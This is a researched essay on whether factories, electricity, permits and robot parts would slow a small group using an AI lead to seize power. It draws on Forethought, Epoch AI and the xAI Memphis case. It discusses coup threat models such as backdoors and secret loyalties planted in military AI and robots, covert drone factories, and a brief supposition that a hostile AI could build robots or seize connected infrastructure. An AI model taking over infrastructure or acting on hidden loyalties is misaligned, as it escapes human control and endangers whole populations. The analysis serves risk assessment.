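# Factories, Robots and Energy as a Bottleneck for a Small Group with an AI Lead

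## Why an AI lead must pass through the physical world

Some researchers who study advanced AI worry that a few people in control of the best systems could use them to seize a country or dominate its economy. Software alone would not be enough for either. A group needs weapons and people or machines to use them if it is to compel others, and factories, energy and land if it is to dominate an economy. All of these take time to get. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argues that building a serious military force today takes many people a long time, and that others would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge a national one. The report also argues that advanced AI could let a small group build up force quickly and in secret.

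On this account, the speed comes from research and the secrecy from doing without workers. Forethought expects that a single AI project could put more thinking into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Large projects now need many workers. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. An employer has to convince that many people that the work is at least acceptable, and any of them might talk. Machines that did the physical work as well as the thinking would remove this check.

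Forethought makes a much fuller case about research than about manufacturing. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. But it acknowledges that building robots able to match people at every task still requires significant technical progress, and a factory without workers needs robots that have already been built. How fast AI systems could turn their ideas into machines is therefore a separate question from how good those ideas are.

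An *AI lead* means access to AI systems clearly more capable than those available to rivals, governments and the public. Forethought gives several reasons to expect one. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, and the first company to automate AI research may widen its lead over the rest. That company's executives could keep the strongest systems to themselves, and would need fewer human researchers once AI did the research. A *small group* means a few people in this position, acting without a state's legal authority. Forethought also worries about presidents and generals, but unlike a private group, they can order weapons through official procurement.

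Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, naming AI companies themselves as a source of risk. He says they control large data centres and the most advanced models, know best how to use those models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. If a group began with these assets, only the data centres would be physical, and a data centre cannot occupy a building or make a generator.

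### Three ways to take power

Tom Davidson, who did much of the research behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, described three threat models in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In a military coup, the plotters take over a state's existing forces, perhaps through a technical backdoor or by persuading the military to go along. In autocratisation, a leader wins office lawfully and then removes the checks on that office. In what Davidson calls *self-built hard power*, the group builds its own armed forces and broad economic strength, then uses them to overthrow the government. Real attempts could combine all three.

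A group that builds its own hard power faces an industrial delay, because it has to obtain the hardware itself. Coups and autocratisation use an army, courts and ministries that already exist, but they face other kinds of delay. For example, Davidson finds it hard to see how an elected leader could gain full control of the United States quickly, because changing the constitution takes large majorities and senators serve six-year terms.

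It is also the threat model with the least historical precedent. Davidson knows of no private group that developed a new technology and then used it to seize a country. Davidson instead offers the atomic bomb, the longbow at Agincourt and Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution as precedents. These support the idea that a technical advantage can let a smaller force beat a larger one, but in each case the advantage belonged to a state that already had soldiers and a way to pay them. Britain's rise was also slow. Davidson cites an analysis by the researcher Carl Shulman in which Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900.

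No private group has ever had millions of expert-level AI workers, so the missing precedent is probably not strong evidence that such a group couldn't build an army without a state's help. It does suggest that past inventors found it hard to turn a new technology into an army without that help, and an AI lead does not obviously remove the difficulty.

### What economic and coercive power require

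*Hard power* is the ability to compel others by force or by controlling things they cannot do without. Davidson's phrase "self-built hard power" covers both armed forces and economic might, which are worth separating because they require different assets. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for states by treating the projection of force and the resources behind national power as separate subjects.

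Economic power comes from selling what others need. To do that, an AI company first needs data centres, chips and electricity, and if it wants to dominate more than software, it then needs factories, robots, mines and land. It would have a long way to go, since according to 80,000 Hours no company today earns as much as 1% of world output. The same article describes a route it calls "outgrowing the world", which it treats as speculative. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI would grow faster than everyone else for long enough to end up with almost all resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the more modest possibility of securing scarce minerals and good sites for power generation before others recognise their importance.

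The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she gives a still longer list of assets: factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to operate them all. A group that still employs people, or buys from companies that do, needs much less.

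Coercive power is force or the credible threat of it. It requires weapons, soldiers or machines to use them, and a way to direct them. Davidson guesses that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough for a coup, because the plotters would need to seize key places and intimidate key people, not defeat the whole army. That guess also assumes that the group's AI is very good at building alliances and at making the group look stronger than it is, since the drones would face a national military if the bluff failed.

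Economic dominance takes an enormous quantity of equipment, most of it legal to own. A coup might take far less, but a government has strong reason to watch for privately held weapons.

The line between them can blur. A company that sells electricity has economic power, but if it threatens to cut off customers who have no other supplier, it is coercing them. The government can still send police to take over the power station, so the threat works only if the company can hold the site or the government is unwilling to risk losing the supply. A factory that makes general-purpose robots also blurs the line because it is *dual-use*, meaning suitable for both civilian and military purposes. For this reason, Forethought wants oversight to depend on what machinery could produce, regardless of what its owners intend.

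### Build, rent or buy, or command

Amodei, writing about a hostile AI and not about a group of people, mentions two ways it could act on the world without human help. As Fortune (2026) reports, it could build an army of robots, or it could take over infrastructure and devices that are already connected. A human group has a further option, which is to pay for the use of what others have built. These options differ mainly in *lead time*, the time from deciding to acquire a physical asset to having it in working order. (Lead time has nothing to do with an AI lead, despite the similar name.)

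Building its own factories gives the group the most control but usually takes the longest. The group must find land, get permits and a power supply, put up the plant, install machinery and get everything working. In Davidson's secret version of self-built hard power, a company has a few factories that appear to make industrial robots but actually make small military drones, with no human staff to notice. This alarming scenario starts after the factories have been built, so it leaves out the time needed to build them.

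A group could avoid much of the construction by placing orders with a *contract manufacturer*, a company that makes products to other companies' designs in its own factories, or by buying a working firm. But both options involve people outside the group. The owner has to agree to the deal, and the staff can see what the factory makes.

Commanding an asset means controlling it without owning it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists ways someone could take over an automated military, among them political subversion, backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyber-warfare. None of these requires construction, but the forces must already exist. Forethought describes four pathways to a coup with military AI: a command structure that gives one person too much authority, secret loyalties in the systems, hacking, and a rapid secret build-out. All except the build-out require the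 state to have already deployed military AI. A group that plans to command forces rather than build them must therefore still wait for the state to procure them.

Davidson imagines independent companies that all build their robots with the same superhuman AI. Whoever controls that AI could plant backdoors in the robots and take them over later.

### The slowest necessary step

Whichever way the group chooses, its total delay depends on which steps must wait for others. A project's *critical path* is the chain of dependent steps that determines the shortest time in which the project can finish. Speeding up work outside that chain does not make the project finish sooner.

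Suppose a group wants a robot factory and has three things to do. (The durations are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic.) Designing the plant takes 6 months. Construction takes 18 months. Connecting the site to the electricity grid takes 24 months. Construction and connection can go on side by side, but neither can start before the design is ready, and the factory needs both before it can open. The total is

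6 + max(18, 24) = 30 months.

If an AI system lets the group finish the design in half a month, twelve times faster than before, the total falls only to 24.5 months, a saving of about 18%. Even an instant design would leave a 24-month wait. If AI-directed crews also halve the construction time to 9 months, the opening date stays the same, because the building can't open until the electricity arrives.

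The picture changes if the group finds a way round the grid. Say it can get its own generators delivered and running in 6 months. The total becomes

0.5 + max(9, 6) = 9.5 months,

and construction now sets the pace. A single substitution has removed 15 months, far more than the brilliant design did, and it has made the faster construction worth having after all.

Anyone who expects fast thinking to produce fast factories has to explain what happens to the slowest physical step. But a step that normally takes two years is a bottleneck only if the group needs it and could not rent, buy or improvise a way around it, and that also has to be shown.

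### The claim to test

In its strongest form, the reassuring view is that the need for physical assets would delay any small private group by years, however good its AI. The delay helps only if it lasts long enough for rivals to catch up or for a government to notice the effort and step in, and neither is certain to happen. Forethought thinks a company with a large enough lead could prolong it by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them. But 80,000 Hours allows that the feedback from automating AI research could be weak, in which case no company would keep a big lead for long and even a moderate industrial delay might be enough.

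The claim could fail if AI shortens the delay itself. AI might produce better designs, direct human crews more efficiently, find substitutes for slow steps, and eventually run robots that build more robots. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill even discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles in size every week. If anything close to that is possible early on, a delay of years could shrink to months.

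The argument could also fail if the group can take command of someone else's army, power grid or fleet of robots instead of building its own. The time it takes to build a new factory would then be a poor guide to how long everyone else has to respond.

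## How long factories, power supplies and permits take

How much AI could shorten the industrial delay depends partly on how long the delay is today, when people plan and run the work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière of the research group Epoch AI estimate this delay directly for robot factories. They assume enormous demand and unlimited money, but with ordinary engineers, managers and workers doing everything. Under these assumptions, they think a new factory could open in 6 to 9 months in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, they expect it to take two years or more.

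The fastest example cited is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial cars in 8 months. A car plant is a useful comparison because assembling a car is mechanically closer to assembling a humanoid robot than most factory work is. But the 8 months exclude any time Tesla spent finding the land and designing the plant, and they end with trial cars, well short of full output. A group without a site should expect to need longer, in China or elsewhere.

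In the West, converting an old plant is much quicker than building a new one. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full refit of an American assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to switch its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles. Ford presumably already had a power supply and much of the workforce, so a newcomer that bought an empty plant might well be slower. In China, new construction is already so fast that a refit saves little time.

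### The steps in order

The group has to find land first, because much of the project depends on the site, including the local rules and the distance to a substation. It can design its production line while it looks, but it can't finish the building plans or apply for most permits until it knows where the plant will stand.

Permit times vary widely with what the plant emits and who objects to it. The air permit review for one gas-fired power plant in Mississippi, discussed below, took more than seven months. A robot assembly plant should pollute far less, unless it burns gas to make its own electricity. While officials review the plans, the group can order machines and apply for a grid connection. It risks losing the money it spends on these if officials refuse the permit, but a rich group in a hurry would probably accept that.

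Builders then put up the shell, and most machines can't be installed until it has a floor and a roof. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time for interior work, server racks and networking. A robot factory may well take longer. Denain and Rivière consider the production line, more than the building, the main part of the job, because engineers have to install precision equipment and develop the process.

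Qualification follows installation and means running the machines until they reliably make parts that meet the specification. It depends on work done in parallel, because it needs installed machines, electricity to run them and people who know how to operate them.

Staffing need not add to the total time. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and Denain and Rivière think workers could be trained during construction. But the factories would need many workers. Agility, an American company, plans to have 500 staff at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot humanoid robot factory. An industry able to make 10 million humanoids a year would need roughly 40,000 people to build its factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A group that wants secrecy may find it harder to hire these workers than to train them.

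### Electricity

In parts of the United States, getting a power connection can take longer than constructing the building. A large new user has to apply for a connection, and the grid may need new equipment before it can carry the load. *Large Load Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives waits of up to seven years in some regions for data centres and other sites that draw more than 20 megawatts. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered reforms to speed up such connections. The law firm Linklaters notes that the orders do not cover utilities outside the regional grid organisations or large users on the main Texas grid, where the state has approved its own process.

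Building a power station and connecting it to the grid is no quicker. In 2025, the median time from requesting a connection was well over three years to a connection agreement and more than five years to commercial operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by the American Public Power Association. The wait may be shortening a little, since plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). These figures cover plants that feed the grid, so they are a poor guide for a factory that only draws from it or a generator that serves only its own site.

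A grid connection also needs transformers, which change the voltage between the transmission lines and the user. Before the pandemic, a large one took 7 to 14 months to arrive. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the wait was well over 24 months in most major markets and close to 36 to 48 months for some specialised units. pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units in the United States.

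Smaller equipment arrives much sooner. In mid-2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 30 weeks for the distribution transformers that serve local networks, according to EE Power. So a modest factory might wait months where the local network has spare capacity, while a giant one would wait years. Much of the alarming evidence about power comes from data centres, and a single robot factory would probably need far less electricity than the largest data centres.

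A group could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity, but new gas turbines are scarce too. Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, says large turbines take more than five years to deliver and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months. Jaffe (2026) reports in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* that GE Vernova has a backlog of 116 gigawatts and is now quoting delivery in 2031. Worldwide orders in 2025 totaled about 100 gigawatts.

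Paying more can shorten the wait, up to a point. S&P Global reported that, according to a Siemens Energy executive, customers willingly pay extra for faster delivery. But Noble traces the shortage to castings, factory space and skilled labour, so a buyer who pays to move up the queue mostly pushes another back.

### xAI in Memphis

The quickest way past these queues has been to use existing buildings and generators. Elon Musk's company xAI did this on a huge scale in and around Memphis, Tennessee. (SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, and the sources call its AI arm both SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI.) Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that the company heard a new data centre could take up to two years, so it looked for a vacant factory. It found a former Electrolux plant in an industrial park that already had power infrastructure.

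The dates and capacities below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*, which rely on satellite images, company disclosures and other records. "IT power" is the power available to the computing equipment alone.

| Site | Start of work | Later date | IT power by then | Months since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 24 April 2024 | 2 September 2024 | 139 MW | 4.3 |
| Colossus 1 | 24 April 2024 | 22 July 2025 | 340 MW | 14.9 |
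| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | 7.7 |
| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 13.2 |
| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 15.5 |

Both projects started with an existing building. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so the site seems to have passed a gigawatt between April and June 2026, which is one to four months later than projected but still very fast.

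At Colossus 1, the generators were mainly a temporary supply until grid power arrived. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview, reports that mobile gas generators arrived in June 2024. By May 2025 the site was drawing 150 megawatts from the grid, and xAI later removed many of its turbines. Colossus 2 had no utility power as of May 2026. Its electricity came from rows of trailer-mounted turbines that xAI had set up at the site of an old power station just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

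These turbines could start quickly because Mississippi's environmental regulator treated them as mobile and temporary, which exempted them from air permits for up to 12 months. According to the court complaint published by Earthjustice (2026), xAI installed and started 27 of them between August and December 2025. The state issued a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts only in March 2026, after a seven-month review (SpaceXSI, *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*, 2026). By then the first computers at Colossus 2 had been running for about five months. By July 2026, regulators counted 69 temporary turbines with a combined capacity of about 1.775 gigawatts.

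Colossus 1 had already caused a similar dispute. The company applied for a permit for 15 turbines in early 2025, and four months later an environmental law group flew over the site and found 35 in operation.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026, when the turbines were already running. The Justice Department joined on the company's side and asked the court to dismiss the case, but the judge refused (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). On 30 October the judge also rejected xAI's request to dismiss and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling let the case go ahead but did not settle whether xAI must pay or switch anything off. Mississippi has let 13 turbines stay past their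 12-month limit because the permanent plant is late, and xAI promises to remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027.

Fines alone might not deter a company like xAI. The law allows up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for a violation that lasts a year, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two sites. An order to shut down the turbines would matter far more, since xAI has told the court that its data centres cannot currently function without them.

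The Memphis sites are good evidence that a private firm can cut years of waiting to months, but weaker evidence that a group planning to seize power could do the same. xAI had friendly state and federal officials, and the Justice Department called its data centre vital to national security. Cleanview also reports that xAI accounts for two thirds of its main turbine rental partner's order book, so the next firm in a hurry may find fewer turbines to rent. A factory also has to qualify its production line, whereas a data centre's servers arrive ready to work.

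### When demand suddenly jumps

A single site is weak evidence of how fast a whole industry can grow. Denain and Rivière looked at industry growth in six cases where war suddenly raised demand for a physical product. They compared annual production multipliers, meaning one year's output divided by the previous year's. The last column below shows the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it.

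| Case | Before the shock | After the shock | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

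From these they conclude that a demand shock speeds up growth by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2. That factor raises the amount by which output multiplies each year, so its effect compounds for as long as the faster growth lasts. Before the shock, American fighter production multiplied by 1.25 each year, which would have almost doubled annual output over three years. At the wartime rate of 2.8, annual output would multiply by about 22 over the same period.

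Only four of the six cases fall inside the range. Synthetic rubber is far above it, partly because production had been flat. Even with massive government funding, the United States needed four years to build that industry from almost nothing, so a high multiplier can still involve a long wait. The American wartime cases also depended on converting car factories to military work, which a private group, unlike a state, cannot order.

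Drones fall below the range and are the strongest evidence that physical capacity does not always take years to build. FPV (first-person-view) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video feed. Production for the war in Ukraine started in artisan workshops rather than conventional factories and rose to more than 2 million a year. The table probably understates how steep this rise was, because its row covers world output, which would dilute a surge from one war. Most of the steps described above are unnecessary for a product simple enough to assemble in a workshop.

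Davidson guessed that 10,000 drones might be enough for a coup, which is less than two days' production at Ukraine's rate of 2 million a year. The comparison makes production look easier than it would be for a small group, because Ukraine had many people building and flying drones and a government that wanted them for a war. Workers, suppliers and weapons laws would still be obstacles, but the time it takes to build a Western factory would not, so arguments that rely on that delay don't apply to small drones.

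### One Western robot factory, month by month

A humanoid robot factory has to go through the full sequence. The timeline below is illustrative. The last three steps on the main path total 24 months, the low end of Denain and Rivière's figure for the West, and the permit takes seven months, like the one in Mississippi. The other durations are assumptions, as is the division of the 24 months among the three steps.

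| Step | Can start when | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Find land and design the plant | at once | 4 |
| Get permits | the site and design are ready | 7 |
| Build the shell | the permits arrive | 12 |
| Install machines | the shell is complete | 7 |
| Qualify the line and make trial robots | machines, power and operators are all ready | 5 |
| Order and receive machines | the design is ready | 12, alongside |
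| Hire and train staff | construction is under way | 9, alongside |
| Get a power supply | the site is ready | P, alongside |

The machines arrive in month 16, well before the shell is complete in month 23, and the staff can finish training in time, so neither affects the opening date. Power might. If P is the number of months it takes, the total is

4 + max(7 + 12 + 7, P) + 5 = 9 + max(26, P).

Power delays the factory only if it takes more than 26 months to arrive. If the site needs only a distribution transformer, which takes about 7 months, trial production ends in month 35. If it needs a large power transformer, which takes about 30 months, trial production ends in month 39. With small gas turbines, which take 18 to 36 months, it ends between months 35 and 45. With a seven-year wait for a grid connection, it ends in month 93, nearly eight years after the start.

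Faster permits help only in some of these cases. With the distribution transformer, an instant permit would bring the end of trial production forward from month 35 to month 28. With the large transformer, it would save no time, because the factory would still be waiting for power. A group in that position would do better to rent generators, as xAI did, which would cut the total to 35 months if the generators arrived in time and officials let them run.

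Buying a closed car plant with a working power supply would save more time. If finding and buying the plant took four months and refitting it took ten, the group could be making robots after 14 months, provided the new use didn't need a slow permit of its own.

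## How many robots can be built, and what limits the number

Even a finished factory can make only as many robots as it has parts for. How much this limit would delay a small group depends on the kind of robot it wants. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025 and, from the trend since 2022, how long each kind's annual output took to double.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for annual output to double |
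|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, the world would make about 75 million of them in 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt that the trend will last. Doubling output is much easier at a few hundred robots than at half a million. Most humanoids also can't yet do much useful work, so people buy them mainly for research or marketing, and current sales are weak evidence of how many a factory owner would want. The trend is still some evidence of future growth, because makers have grown this fast without investing much in automated production lines.

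The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because customers already use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600, more than 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

Robot arms are the oldest kind of robot and among the most useful. According to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), factories already have five million working robots, most of them presumably arms. A group automating production could therefore start without humanoids on jobs that a fixed arm can do. It would want humanoids or something similar for the many jobs that still need a person to walk around and handle different objects.

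### The reducer ceiling

The scarcest parts of a humanoid are its reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little torque, or turning force. A *reducer* is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for torque, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them, in three main types. The table uses the parts list of a fairly basic humanoid. (Denain and Rivière's totals imply the figure of 12 strain wave gears.)

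| Type of reducer | Typical place | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | thighs | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | elbows | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | wrists and fingers | about 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

Each robot needs all three types, so the scarcest type sets the limit:

min(3,000,000 ÷ 6, 2,000,000 ÷ 4, 12,000,000 ÷ 12) = 500,000 humanoids a year.

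This is about 30 times the output of 2025. It is a theoretical maximum, because it assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid. Other parts would run short later. The world makes enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras are not a constraint, since a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

Better hands would require more reducers per robot, so fewer robots could be built. Denain and Rivière put Tesla's current Optimus humanoid at roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) per hand, and they think hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. The basic robot above has 22 reducers, so tripling would add 44. If the extra ones were all strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of those, and current output would be enough for only about 214,000 robots a year. The number may be even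 lower, because finger reducers are much smaller than the others and existing suppliers may not have the right machines to make them.

A buyer may not need such hands, though. Warehouse work and light manufacturing often don't require full dexterity, and a robot with good software can do precise work with simple grippers.

The supply of reducers can also grow. Makers work to tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres needed for chips, and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans. If demand suddenly jumped, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers therefore strongly limit how many robots anyone could build next year, but would limit production much less by 2030.

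### What the world could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. They ask how fast the world could be making robots three years later. For humanoids, they count only about two years of full-speed production, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories.

| Annual rate at the end of 2030 | Achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
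|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | no figure given |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Like their factory times, these ranges assume human managers. They also don't account for robots helping to build more robots, which could speed up growth.

Market forecasters expect far fewer humanoids. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China alone, according to a report carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). These forecasts are probably lower mostly because they assume less demand. The forecasters project a market that grows as robots gradually improve, while Denain and Rivière assume a sudden leap in ability and unlimited money. Denain and Rivière's ranges are the better guide for a group whose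 AI could make robots do most manual work.

### Production in late 2026

Humanoid production has risen steeply since those estimates for 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports more than 16,000 in the third quarter, which matches the whole of 2025, and 38,000 in the first nine months. Counterpoint forecasts just over 50,000 for the year, about 3.1 times the 2025 figure, which would mean annual output is doubling roughly every seven months.

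Other counts of first-half shipments differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, which counted only Chinese makers. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry report that put the figure above 40,000.

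Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 sales in the same six months, including small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. Only 6,000 were full-size humanoids with what it calls embodied intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). The 6,000 figure is more relevant to replacing adult workers with robots.

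Nearly all humanoid robots come from China. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of first-half shipments. Unitree's total had reached around 18,000 by August, counting only two-legged models. AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). American makers such as Tesla and Figure each shipped only a few hundred robots in 2025, according to Stanciuc's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped* (2026), which also reports that more than half of the hundred most important suppliers of reducers, servo motors and similar components are Chinese.

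Robot makers are adding factory capacity faster than they can show orders for it. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, opened a plant in Liuzhou on 12 September with a stated capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH lance une usine de 10 000 robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the line should assemble one robot every ten minutes, but that UBTECH has disclosed no firm orders. At that rate, making 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or one shift a day for most of a year. In principle, the plant could make several times as many by running day and night, if it had the parts. UBTECH delivered only about a thousand humanoids in the first half of 2026. Unitree plans a plant that would take two years to build and could make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year.

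Tesla is making the main American attempt at this scale. In May it stopped making two car models at its Fremont plant in California and converted their line to build its Optimus robot. EconoTimes reports that Tesla announced the start of production there in its third-quarter update of 21 October, labelling it an "Early Ramp", but gave no production rate or annual capacity.

Citing the news site The Information, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers want a line capable of making more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000 a week.

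At 20,000 a week, Tesla would make about a million robots a year. If each needed as many planetary reducers as the basic humanoid above, Tesla would need twice the world's current output of them. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in an earnings call transcribed by AllMind AI that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to scale up because "there is no supply chain", so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. Musk's earlier targets are also a reason for caution, since he predicted roughly 10,000 Optimus robots for 2025 and Electrek reports that Tesla missed this target entirely.

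### How much useful work they do

Shipment totals include humanoids that dance in theme parks as well as those that work in factories. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, research and data collection, 19% to service and guide work, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Manufacturing, warehouses and logistics together received only about 4,000 robots worldwide. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and public venues. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) concludes that mass production has exceeded proven demand.

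Some of those 4,000 robots do real work. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that an AgiBot humanoid worked on an electronics production line for 140 hours without a break and succeeded 99.9% of the time. At a bearing factory in South Carolina, a humanoid called Digit moves 25-pound baskets from a press to a washing machine for eight hours a day, with a break to recharge. It costs $10 to $25 an hour, compared with about $20 for a new employee, according to IIoT World. But it does only one job, and safety rules require it to work inside a plastic cage. Across all its customers, Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours, about as much as 31 full-time employees work in a year.

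Robots still fail often at harder tasks. In March 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi published results from a three-hour run in which a humanoid fitted nuts on its car assembly line. The robot kept up with the line's 76-second cycle and succeeded 90.2% of the time, according to the website Live in the Future. That is about 14 failures in 142 cycles, far too many for a car factory, where trained workers succeed more than 99% of the time.

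UBTECH says its robots are only about half as efficient as people, and hopes to reach 80% by 2027. VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* adds that people have to swap the robots' hands when the task changes. Lambert says Tesla's robots have fragile hands and its suppliers can't maintain quality at volume. Tesla uses most of its robots for testing, training and data collection, and the few at work in its factories do specific programmed tasks under supervision.

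Batteries are another limit. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, while a human shift lasts eight to twelve.

An AI lead would help robots do their tasks better, but software can't recharge a battery or mend a broken finger. The American company Figure tested its humanoids on household tasks in 30 homes they had never been in. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Better training can evidently make a humanoid far more useful without any new hardware. A group with much better AI might therefore get more work out of existing robots than their makers can, so the robots' poor performance today is only limited reassurance.

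### Buying 100,000 humanoids in a year

Money would not be the main obstacle for a private group that wanted 100,000 humanoids within twelve months. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* projects that an advanced humanoid will cost $20,000 to $30,000, so the fleet would cost $2 to $3 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay about that much for two months of computing at the Memphis sites.

Obtaining the robots would be much harder. To find the share of world output the group would need, divide 100,000 by the number of humanoids made worldwide that year.

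| World output in the year of purchase | Basis | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | the third quarter of 2026, times four | 156% |
| 155,000 | 50,000 in 2026, then the same growth again in 2027 | 65% |
| 200,000 | Denain and Rivière's projected annual rate for the end of 2027 | 50% |
| 500,000 | today's reducer ceiling | 20% |
| 1.5–3 million | their achievable range for the end of 2030 | 3–7% |

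At the current production rate, the purchase would be impossible even if every other customer gave up its order. In 2027 it would probably take more than half of the world's output. By 2030 it might be an ordinary large order, but only if production has grown as much as Denain and Rivière think it could after a surge in demand.

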